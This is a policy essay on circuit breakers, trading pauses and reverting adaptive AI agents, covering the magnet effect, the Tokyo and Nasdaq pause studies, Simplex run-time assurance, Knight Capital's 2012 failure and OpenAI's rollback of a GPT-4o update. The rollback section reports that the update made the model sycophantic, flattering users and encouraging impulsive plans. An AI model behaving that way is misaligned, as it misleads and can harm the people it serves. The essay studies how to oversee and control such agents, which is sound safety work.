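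According to the hours Stake gives, this arrangement does not cover overnight trading, so a 7% fall at midnight would not trigger a Level 1 halt. The E-mini already traded almost around the clock in 2010 and had its own safeguard. A regulator could not simply apply a rule based on the previous day's close to agents that never stop. It could instead use a moving reference, as the single-share pilot did with its five-minute window, but a slow decline might then never trigger a pause.

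### From the trigger to the reopening auction

Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 6,000. Today's triggers are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The index reaches 5,580 at 11am, and trading stops until at least 11:15am. It reopens, falls again and reaches 5,220 at 1:40pm, so trading stops until at least 1:55pm. If it then drops to 4,800, the market closes for the day. All three levels are based on yesterday's close, so Level 2 is 13% below that close but only about 6.5% below Level 1. If the index first touched 5,580 at 3:30pm, trading would continue.

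An index is a calculation and has no orders, so each share needs its own reopening price. Suppose a share last traded at $93 before the 11am halt. Buyers have left orders for 100 shares at $93, 100 at $90 and 300 at $80, and an investor wants to sell 500 shares at any price. In continuous trading, the investor's order would fill all three bids at an average of $84.60 and leave the last price at $80, which could trigger stop orders.

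However, the halt begins first, so the investor's order waits. During the next 15 minutes, new buyers offer to buy 300 shares at up to $96, 400 at up to $95 and 500 at up to $94. New sellers offer 200 shares at $93 or more, 300 at $94 or more and 400 at $96 or more. A typical auction uses the price at which the most shares can trade.

| Possible price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that could trade |
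|---|---|---|---|
| $92 | 1,300 | 500 | 500 |
| $93 | 1,300 | 700 | 700 |
| $94 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $95 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 |
| $96 | 300 | 1,400 | 300 |

The share reopens at $94, and everyone whose order succeeds trades at that price. The investor who would have accepted any price receives $94 a share.

The improvement comes entirely from the new buyers, because an auction matches the available orders at one price but doesn't add demand. If no new buyers had arrived, the auction price would have been $80, the price at which the most shares could trade. The investor would then have received $80 a share for all 500, less than in continuous trading.

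### Which reasons for pausing hold among machines?

FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, says these controls guard against three kinds of event: obvious errors, large aggressive orders and feedback loops.

A pause gives people time to find errors. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, the then CFTC commissioner called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to restore order. This benefit depends heavily on people reacting, and five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a suspicious order. The advisers who reviewed the crash thought the E-mini pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, warned that it could be too short if major news broke.

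Machines could make the check much faster, since a program can compare a price with a second source in milliseconds. But the error must not have affected that source, and a pause doesn't help if every agent consults the same faulty feed again. When a person has to decide something, such as whether a strange order was deliberate, the pause must last as long as that person takes, however fast the agents are.

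When someone places a large sell order, buyers need time to arrive. In May 2010, high-frequency traders were already in the market and could act quickly, but they would hold only a limited number of contracts. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the firms that normally keep futures and share prices in line had also reached their risk limits, and that others needed several minutes to replace them. Raising such a limit or committing new money may require a person's approval, even if a program places the orders.

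This reason would still partly apply in a market made up entirely of machines, provided that other agents had spare capacity and different strategies. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the chance of a flash crash depended on the ratio of high-frequency traders that consume available orders to investors who trade on what companies are worth. If nearly all the agents belonged to the high-frequency group, there would be few other participants to step in during a pause.

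Of the ways a pause works, breaking a feedback loop depends least on human reaction. While trading is stopped, no new prices can trigger stop orders and no new volume can speed up a selling program. This works equally well on people and machines, as long as the pause outlasts the agent's memory of earlier trading. The fund's program in 2010 counted trades over the previous minute. If trading had been steady, a five-second pause would have cut that count by only a twelfth, while a full minute would have brought it to zero.

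Agents that learn may retain whatever caused the problem, however long the pause lasts. In the two-road model, if nobody drives for a day, there are no delays to learn from, so every navigation agent keeps the probabilities it had. The traffic swing resumes the next morning where it stopped. The language-model depositors in the simulated bank run would likewise return to the same weak balance sheet, unless the bank had used the pause to raise cash.

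## Do enforced pauses calm markets?

Most exchanges use enforced pauses, but researchers still disagree about whether they calm markets. In *Circuit Breakers*, a 2016 survey of trading venues, 86% of respondents had circuit breakers, up from 60% in 2008. Two detailed studies of pauses in single shares reached opposite conclusions about volatility, or how widely prices swing. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that US share prices were about twice as volatile after a pause as they would have been without one. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found that pauses in Tokyo cut volatility by about 31%.

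### The missing comparison

Exchanges pause trading in a share only when its price is already moving violently. A share that has just paused will therefore usually be more volatile than one that hasn't, even if the pause helped, so comparing the two is a poor test of whether pauses work. In the Tokyo data, a simple comparison shows higher volatility after pauses, but Kasahara and Yamada find lower volatility once they correct for the turmoil that triggered them.

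Kasahara and Yamada describe a 1994 study in which Lee and colleagues compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with "pseudo-halts", periods when the same share made a similar move at a similar time but kept trading. Volume and volatility were higher after the real halts. But officials then decided when to halt a share, so they may have stopped trading when they expected important news.

A rule can also affect prices on days when no pause occurs, because traders know that one might happen. To measure this effect, researchers have to compare the market with one that lacks the rule, in another period or country where other things differ too.

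### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of a market price to move faster towards a level at which trading will halt. Something similar could happen on a power grid if the operator could freeze all car charging. A charger that detected the load nearing the level that triggers a freeze would benefit from charging immediately, before the freeze began. If many chargers did so, they would cause the freeze.

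*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a model in which this happens without panic. Two groups of investors trade one share for a day. The share pays a dividend at the end of the day, and news about its size arrives continuously. The optimists start with 90% of the wealth, and their forecast is correct. The pessimists expect the dividend to grow more slowly, by 2% a day. If the price falls 5% below its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

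While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. They can take this risk because they can sell as soon as the price starts to fall. The price is then a weighted average of what the two groups think the share is worth:

P = 1 / (w₁/V₁ + w₂/V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of total wealth.

Nobody can sell once the market closes, so an investor with debts could lose everything if the news kept getting worse. The optimists therefore sell enough shares before the halt to repay all their borrowing. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and will do so only at a price they consider fair. The price at the trigger therefore equals V₂, no matter how little of the wealth the pessimists own.

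Suppose the price reaches the trigger a quarter of the way through the day, when the optimists think the share is worth $100. The pessimists think it is worth about $98.50, because they expect slower growth for the rest of the day. Losses on borrowed money have reduced the optimists' wealth to about 80% of the total. Without a circuit breaker, the formula gives a price of $99.70. With one, the price is $98.50, or 1.2% lower. That gap matches the largest that Chen and colleagues report for that time of day. Three-quarters of the way through the day, when a closure would be shorter, the gap is at most 0.3%.

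The price has to reach the pessimists' valuation by the time it hits the trigger, so it falls faster than the news alone would justify. In the model, the news gives the share a daily volatility of about 3%. With the circuit breaker, volatility at the trigger rises to 6% if the price gets there a quarter of the way through the day, and to 4.5% if it gets there three-quarters of the way through. The extra volatility makes the price more likely to hit the trigger within a given period, such as the next ten minutes. The increase is tiny when the price is far from the trigger, grows as the price approaches it, and vanishes when the price is so close that it would reach that level with or without the rule.

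A regulator who chose a trigger using price records from before the rule existed would therefore underestimate how often the rule would stop trading. The regulator might also misjudge the results, because the rule improves some measures of stability and worsens others. In the model, the circuit breaker makes it less likely that a day's highest and lowest prices will differ by more than 6.5%, but it makes differences between 4.5% and 6.5% more common, along with very high volatility within the day.

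The model leaves out the problems that pauses are supposed to solve, since nobody in it panics, misreads a price or lacks information. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) studies one such problem, runs on shares that resemble bank runs. A halt that interrupted a run could be worthwhile even if it added some volatility beforehand.

The result also depends on how much investors can lose during a closure. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which the news arrives in 500 steps a day, which limits the possible loss and lets optimists keep some of their debt. When the optimists began with 30% or 60% of the wealth, the circuit breaker still lowered prices and raised volatility. When they began with 90%, as in the main example, it raised prices and lowered volatility. A halt may therefore cause a magnet effect, but not in every case.

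In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared the model with real trading. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from its next trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely. These results fit the model. However, a market close to its trigger has also just fallen a long way and might have been volatile without any rule, so the data cannot completely separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the fall.

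### The halts of 1997, 2016 and 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its share prices. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it fell 7%, the market closed for the day. The index hit both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It hit both again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

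The US market had behaved similarly in 1997, as the table shows. The US figures are for the Dow Jones index in 1997 and the S&P 500 in 2020.

| Halt | First trigger | Length of first halt | Second trigger | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 350 points (4.54%) | 30 minutes | 550 points (about 7.1%), closing the market | Hit the second trigger in 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes | 7%, closing the market | Hit the second trigger in 7 minutes |
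| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes | 7%, closing the market | Hit the second trigger, ending a 30-minute session |
| US, four halts between 9 and 18 March 2020 | 7% | 15 minutes | 13%, for another 15-minute halt | Never hit the second trigger |

In 1997 and 2016, the second trigger was only two or three percentage points below the first. Anyone still holding shares when trading resumed knew that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. In March 2020, the second trigger was six percentage points below the first, and hitting it would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes. If the magnet effect is real, the rush to sell should have been greater in 1997 and 2016, and the outcomes fit this.

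But these are only a few days, and the news was different on each. The US market stabilised the day after the 1997 closure, perhaps because the closure helped or because the selling was ending anyway. The Chinese result looks worse because the halts came so close together. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the circuit breakers failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with available information.

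Observers disagree about whether the trading halts of March 2020 helped. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 neared its trigger. He thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, judged the halts more favourably, using detailed records of trades and quotes from around the four halts, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022).

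The federation associated the halts with higher share returns, lower trading costs, less selling pressure and more informative prices. In *ASX Offers an Australian Perspective on Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, it also reports that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trades just before a halt, the reverse of the magnet effect. Exchanges have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. All four halts also occurred during one crisis, within ten days, so even a careful study has little to compare.

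### Pauses in single shares

Pauses in single shares provide much more evidence than market-wide pauses, because they happen far more often. Hautsch and Horvath collected all 1,513 automatic pauses on Nasdaq from June 2010 to June 2014. They kept 195 of them, in 166 shares, with enough trading before and after the pause to measure minute-by-minute changes.

They compared the changes in volatility around the pauses with those around similar price moves between January 2009 and May 2010, before the rule existed. In that period they found 1,755 occasions when the same shares had moved by more than 5% in five minutes, about nine for each pause, and matched them to the pauses by share and direction. For example, if volatility rose by 300 percentage points around a pause and by 100 around a similar earlier move, they would attribute the other 200 to the rule.

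Volatility was higher than in the comparison group for half an hour before a pause, which supports the magnet effect. It was twice as high for about half an hour afterwards. The gap between buyers' and sellers' best prices, a cost of trading, also widened. In the published article, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) concluded that pauses do not "cool off" markets.

The pauses also had benefits. Even before trading stopped, more traders were willing to bet against the price trend, apparently because the rule protected them from an extreme loss. During the pause they revised their orders, and the price implied by those orders quickly moved close to the price at which the share later traded. A pause could therefore help investors find a sensible price and still be followed by half an hour of more volatile trading.

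The comparison has weaknesses. Kasahara and Yamada point out that the types of traders and the amount of high-frequency trading may have changed between the two periods, even if average volatility and trading volume did not. Until April 2013, only a 10% move triggered a pause, but a move of just over 5% was enough to enter the comparison group, so some of the extra volatility may reflect larger shocks. The sample also leaves out any pause followed by another within two hours, so it provides little evidence about repeated halts like those in China.

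Kasahara and Yamada used a feature of the Tokyo rule to avoid comparing two periods. The exchange sets its limits in yen, not as a percentage of the price. If two shares both have a limit of 30 yen, for example, one priced at 1,000 yen can move by 3% before it pauses, but one priced at 1,500 yen can move by only 2%. The second share is more likely to pause after the same percentage move, for a reason that has little to do with the company or the day's news, so the assignment of pauses is close to random.

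The study applied the method to pauses at the start of the day, using data on Japan's 500 most valuable listed firms from January 2014 to March 2021. About 9% of the 873,000 daily observations included such a pause. Volatility in the half-hour after trading began was 31% lower with a pause than without. The effect faded over the morning but was still visible 90 minutes later. Trading costs also fell.

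The improvement came mainly from new orders. While trading was paused, investors who thought the price had moved too far placed orders in the opposite direction, which reversed about 14% of the overnight price change before trading started. On 13 March 2020, during the Covid-19 crash, the orders waiting at 9am implied a price of 5,850 yen for Toyota, well below its limit. By the time trading began at 9:09am, new orders had raised it to 5,926 yen.

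The two studies could both be right because they measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had a pause rule with one that didn't, so their result includes any rush to trade before a pause (the magnet effect). Kasahara and Yamada looked only at a market where the rule already existed, and mostly at pauses before the day's trading had started, when no such rush was possible. Pausing at the open could therefore help even if there is a magnet effect during the day.

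The Tokyo result is also an average for borderline cases, in which a slightly wider limit would have avoided the pause. It does not cover extreme crashes that would cross any reasonable limit. Pauses helped less when a volatile share had recently lost value, especially if the whole market was falling. Investors also reversed price rises more readily than falls. These findings are discouraging for regulators because pauses seem most necessary in falling markets.

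### Halting every venue at once

During the flash crash, some orders moved to exchanges that were still trading. The UK government later commissioned a review of coordinated halts, *Harmonized circuit breakers* (Subrahmanyam, 2012). In the US, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's price limits on share futures match the triggers for market-wide halts in the shares themselves, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy.

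Coordinating halts seems well justified where orders could otherwise move to another market, but it does not create buyers. The halt of October 1997 covered shares, share options and index futures, and prices still fell to the next trigger within half an hour of reopening. Coordination might even strengthen the magnet effect. In the model by Chen and colleagues, investors sell early because they will be unable to sell during the closure. An investor who could still trade on another exchange would have less reason to hurry.

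Even when trading in a share pauses on every exchange, other shares keep trading. Hautsch and Horvath found that after a pause, the price of the affected share moved less closely with the market and with the shares of other companies in its industry. A similar problem could arise if a regulator paused only one group of AI agents, because the others would keep acting with less reliable information about what the paused agents would do next.

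### A pause among language-model traders

Traders built on language models could respond to a pause differently from the people and programs in these studies. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulated market based partly on the measured behaviour of such traders. The market runs for an hour, and each agent manages 300 shares for one investor. An agent takes 240 seconds to reach each decision, and if it decides to sell, it sells all its shares. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below the share's underlying value.

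The simulation also includes a version of the current US rule for single shares. The price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The agents' orders wait in a queue until trading resumes.

To estimate the effect of a fake headline under these settings, suppose that it persuades 340 agents to sell shares worth $100 each. Their decisions are spread over 240 seconds, so they sell about 425 shares a second. The price would have to fall by around $5.30 before the other traders bought shares that quickly. It would therefore hit the 5% limit and trigger a pause after 15 seconds, when only about 20 of the agents had sold.

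The other 320 would decide during the pause, because it lasts longer than their 240-second cycle. By the time trading resumed, they would have placed orders to sell about 96,000 shares. Unless someone had exposed the headline as fake or new buyers had arrived, the pause would have queued the sell orders without reducing them.

A different safeguard in the simulation stops agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. The fake headline has no second source, so the agents would ignore it and have no reason to sell. A pause is more useful against errors nobody has anticipated, provided the agents use the time to recheck the news and cancel orders that no longer make sense.

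### Which designs have the best support?

The evidence favours triggers that are wide compared with normal price swings. Chen told Vereckey that a tight trigger "could backfire", and that China should have chosen a wider one than the US because its market was more volatile. Pauses became more frequent after the US narrowed its trigger for single shares. Nasdaq had 400 pauses in almost three years under the original rule, and 1,113 in about 15 months under its replacement. The replacement halved the permitted move to 5%, but it also measured the move from an average price, which is slower to adjust, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

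The halts of 1997 and 2016 suggest that a rule with several triggers should leave a large gap between them, particularly if the last one closes the market for the day. Chen would also look beyond prices and pause trading only when there is direct evidence that the market has stopped working properly. This would avoid halting a market that is falling for good reason, but it would be harder to automate, and regulators would have to agree on what counts as evidence.

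Good evidence from Tokyo supports short pauses that end when conditions improve. Trading there resumes as soon as new orders bring the price within its limit, and otherwise the exchange widens the limit every three minutes. The median pause lasts three minutes, but pauses last longer when buyers and sellers are further apart. Hautsch and Horvath likewise found that most of the useful adjustment happened early in the pause, and suspected that having a rule mattered more than the pause's exact length.

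This is a concern for the design by Tomašev and colleagues, in which a market of AI agents would stay closed until someone had diagnosed the problem. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the longer a closure will last, the more reason investors have to sell before it. Agents facing a closure of unknown length could have an even stronger reason to finish trading before it starts. Keeping the order book open, as Tokyo does, would not reduce this incentive, but publishing a maximum length might.

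The magnet effect remains disputed. Sifat and Mohamad's 2019 survey, *Circuit breakers as market stability levers*, found that circuit breakers were still controversial, and their 2020 survey of the magnet effect found that researchers had disagreed about it for nearly three decades. They add that most empirical work has looked at what happens after a halt, while the magnet effect occurs before one. Researchers could test the effect more directly with AI agents than in real markets by running the same agents through the same shock with and without a pause rule, and recording what they do before the trigger.

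## Can agents safely return to an earlier strategy?

An agent can safely return to an earlier strategy if that strategy still suits its surroundings and the agent switches early enough. Engineers can often prove that both conditions hold for a single aircraft or robot. Proving this for a group of adapting agents is much harder, because each agent's surroundings include the other agents, which may have changed since anyone tested the old strategy. Unlike a pause, though, reversion can remove the strategy that caused the problem.

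### What a reversion restores

Returning an AI agent to last month's version can mean several things, because an operator can restore some parts of the agent without the others. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold" that gives it tools and memory.

| What the operator restores | What changes | What can stay the same |
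|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training, which determine its responses | Instructions, and notes from recent tasks |
| Instructions | The standing text that tells the model how to behave | What the model learned |
| Software version | The code that connects the model to its tools | The messages that other systems now send it |
| Permissions | The accounts, tools and spending limits open to the agent | The way it chooses among the actions it still has |
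| Control by a separate fallback | A simpler strategy takes over | The main strategy, which waits unchanged |

Reverting an agent may achieve little if it restores the wrong part. If the agent learned a bad habit from its own notes on recent tasks, an earlier version of the model will still read those notes. In the two-road model, suppose 250,000 cars are swinging between the roads and a regulator resets every navigation agent to an even split. If 51% of the traffic takes route one the next day, the shares on the following six mornings are 48.5%, 52.2%, 46.6%, 55.0%, 42.5% and 61.0%. Large swings return within a week because the agents still overreact to delays.

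The right remedy depends on what caused the swing. If a software update had raised the learning rate from 0.012 to 0.02, restoring the old rate would end it. If the learning rate had always been 0.02 and the swing began because more cars joined the roads, the agents would have no better version to go back to.

None of these changes reverses what an agent has already done, so a shop whose agent bought too much stock still has that stock.

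### Handing control to a fallback

Engineers have a well-developed method called run-time assurance for the last row of the table. A monitor watches the system while it operates, and a backup takes over when the main controller is about to break a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter during a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

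One widely used form of reversion is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module switches between them. The aim is to combine the simple controller's safety with the complex one's performance.

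Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting method correct but can't prove the same for a faster one. They can run the fast method, check that its output is in order, and use the slow method if the check fails or time runs out. As long as the fast method can only rearrange the items, the final list will be right.

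In a physical system, a monitor can check whether the backup could keep the system safe after a command, and reject the command if not, even though it often can't determine whether the command is the best one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

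This is a real case of an earlier strategy serving as a fallback. It suits an aircraft well because the physics of flight did not change while engineers developed the new controller, so decades of experience with the old control laws remained relevant. An old trading strategy lacks this advantage if the other traders have changed.

### Why the switch must come before the limit

The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit. For a car approaching a wall, it includes every position and speed at which the car has not yet hit the wall. The recoverable set is smaller. It contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the car within the limit from then on. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the safe set, but no brakes can save it. (Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set".)

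Suppose that a car travels at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, towards an obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², but it takes half a second to act. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the distance the car needs is

vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

At 20 metres per second, the monitor must switch to braking at least 50 metres before the obstacle. At 30 metres per second the car needs 105 metres, so a fixed 50-metre trigger would be far too late. The size of the recoverable set also depends on the fallback. With brakes half as strong, the car would need 90 metres at 20 metres per second.

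Hammond and colleagues suggest reversion when a system's behaviour goes outside its bounds. If the bound is the point at which harm occurs, reversion would start too late to prevent it. A regulator would have to set an earlier trigger, and base its distance from the bound on how fast the system can deteriorate and how long reversion takes.

A monitor can use a boundary that engineers calculated in advance, or it can keep simulating what would happen if the fallback took over now. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable set as the main constraint on a safe switching rule.

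Run-time assurance is attractive for adaptive agents because its safety proof doesn't depend on the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the proof when that controller changes, so an agent could keep learning under the same monitor. But the proof assumes that the model of the surroundings is accurate and that the safety parts keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee can fail if a software fault crashes the monitor or the fallback.

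### Why several agents weaken the guarantee

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to groups. Each robot has its own monitor and fallback, and switches to the fallback if the worst possible move in the next time step could make a collision unavoidable. While the fallbacks are in control, each robot in a pair makes half the correction needed to keep them apart, so they don't have to negotiate.

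In one test, 15 simulated robots moved as a flock for 50 seconds. Without the monitors, some robots came closer together than the minimum distance until the flock settled at around 40 seconds. With the monitors, every robot stayed at least that far from the others, and the fallbacks were in control for only 2.47% of the time on average. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the group stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state, all the robots are of the same type and run the same scheme, and each can sense its neighbours accurately.

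These conditions can determine whether a fallback works. Suppose two robots are moving directly towards each other at 2.5 m/s each, and both can brake at 5 m/s². If both brake, the gap between them shrinks by 1.25 metres before they stop. If only one responds, it has to stop and then back away until it matches the other's speed, and the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres. If they start two metres apart, they can avoid a collision only if both respond. If one has since learned not to brake, the other's fallback may fail even though it works exactly as it did in testing.

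*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles dependence between parts of a system through contracts, in which each part guarantees its own behaviour as long as stated assumptions about the rest hold. An adaptive agent without its own monitor can learn behaviour that violates its contract.

The same problem arises with strategies that don't seem dangerous. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Last month both kept left, but both have since learned to keep right. The table shows how many deliveries each robot makes in an hour, with robot A's number first.

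| | Robot B keeps left (old) | Robot B keeps right (new) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A keeps left (old)** | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Robot A keeps right (new)** | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |

Now a faulty sensor reading makes robot A alone return to the strategy it used last month. The robots start blocking each other, and total deliveries fall from 20 an hour to four. The earlier strategy worked because robot B was also keeping left.

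In other cases, the new strategies are the problem. Suppose two agents book delivery slots through one server. They used to wait a minute after a refusal, but both have learned to retry immediately. The server now spends most of its time refusing requests. This table shows how many bookings each agent makes in an hour, with agent A's number first.

| | Agent B waits (old) | Agent B retries at once (new) |
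|---|---|---|
| **Agent A waits (old)** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Agent A retries at once (new)** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both agents revert, each goes from three bookings an hour to six. If only one does, it drops to one booking while the other rises to eight, so neither operator has a reason to go first. This supports a compulsory rule that binds both operators, since both would gain from it.

But the benefit may not last. After a joint reversion, either agent could raise its bookings from six to eight by retrying immediately, so agents that continue to learn would probably drift back to the new strategy. To prevent this, the regulator would have to restrict their updates or change the server so that immediate retries no longer gain an agent extra bookings.

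### How Knight Capital made a failure worse

A partial return to old software can do damage even when one company controls every machine. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It wrote new router code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A marker attached to an order, called a flag, had once activated Power Peg. The programmers reused this flag to activate the new code.

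Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. When Knight installed the new code in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

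On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

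Knight's old code had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag. When the fault appeared on launch day, Knight responded naturally by removing the latest change, but orders still carried the flag. Similarly, robot A went back to keeping left in a corridor where robot B no longer did.

The router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or some 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Even a perfect reversion at that point would only have prevented further trades.

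Knight's staff had time to act, as an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, starting at about 8:01am. But the system had not been designed to raise alarms, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop the orders. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It announced in a press release that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

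The case is more worrying for reversion among independent agents because Knight's situation was simpler. Its router was not an adaptive agent, its eight servers were not competing with one another, and it owned them all and could change them without anyone's permission. Even so, Knight did not know that one server still ran the old code, and its attempt at reversion spread the fault.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

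OpenAI carried out a much larger reversion in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and could encourage their anger or impulsive plans. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported 500 million active users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to detect the problem and about five to complete the reversion.

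OpenAI was slow to detect the problem partly because most of the tests before release had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but small trials suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Harm that appears only when parts are combined is even harder to predict when the parts belong to different companies.

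The episode is good evidence that a company can restore an earlier version of a very widely used model in about a day, if it controls every copy and has kept that version. But it is weak evidence about interacting agents, because OpenAI's account covers how the model treated its users, not whether programs built on it affected one another.

The reversion also happened in stages, with free users getting the old version back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Running two versions at once matters little when people are having separate conversations, but it could be the most dangerous part of reverting agents that have to coordinate, like the robots in the corridor. A reversion that takes a day would also be far too slow for a failure as fast as Knight's.

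### What a workable rule would have to specify

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) lists the lack of any rollback among the typical failures of large automated fleets. Telukunta and colleagues reviewed 22 tools for managing AI agents and judged that none fully covered problems that emerge when agents interact. A rule that only told operators to be ready to revert would leave them to work out the hardest parts of reverting themselves.

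The rule would first have to define a stored version, which would need to include the agent's instructions, software, permissions and memory as well as its model weights, since all of these affect its behaviour. Operators would need a record of the message formats that the version expects, which would have exposed the problem with Knight's flag. They would also need to delete versions that no longer work. Knight kept Power Peg on its servers for nine years after retiring it. A company that rents its model from a developer could promise reversion only if the developer agreed to keep the old model available.

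Each stored version would need testing with the agents it would meet today, including the mixtures of versions that could occur during a switch. With ten agents and two versions of each, there are 1,024 combinations, and the tests can go out of date whenever an agent learns something new. A simple fallback that never changes is easier to test than a succession of learned strategies. For car chargers, it could be a fixed timetable with a random delay. The delay would also reduce the risk of a surge when many chargers switch at once.

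The trigger has to leave enough time for the reversion to finish. In the two-road model with 250,000 cars, an imbalance grows by up to 50% each morning. Suppose the roads become dangerous when traffic is 30 percentage points away from an even split, and restoring a slower learning rate takes two days. The regulator would have to act at about 13 points, because 13.3 × 1.5² is roughly 30. Acting at 25 points would probably be too late. If reversion took four days, the trigger would have to be about six points, close enough to ordinary variation to cause false alarms.

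Whether agents should revert together or one at a time depends on how their strategies interact. The robots in the corridor should stop, change together and then restart, because mixing strategies is worse than having all the robots use either one. The booking agents could change one at a time, since total bookings rise from six to nine after the first reversion and to 12 after the second. But the first agent to revert loses bookings until the other follows, so its operator would want a firm deadline for the second reversion.

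Somebody also needs the power to enforce that order. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. One organisation can reach every agent on its own only in the first setting. In the second, the shared rules could require members to revert on request. In the third, a regulator might not know which agents were involved.

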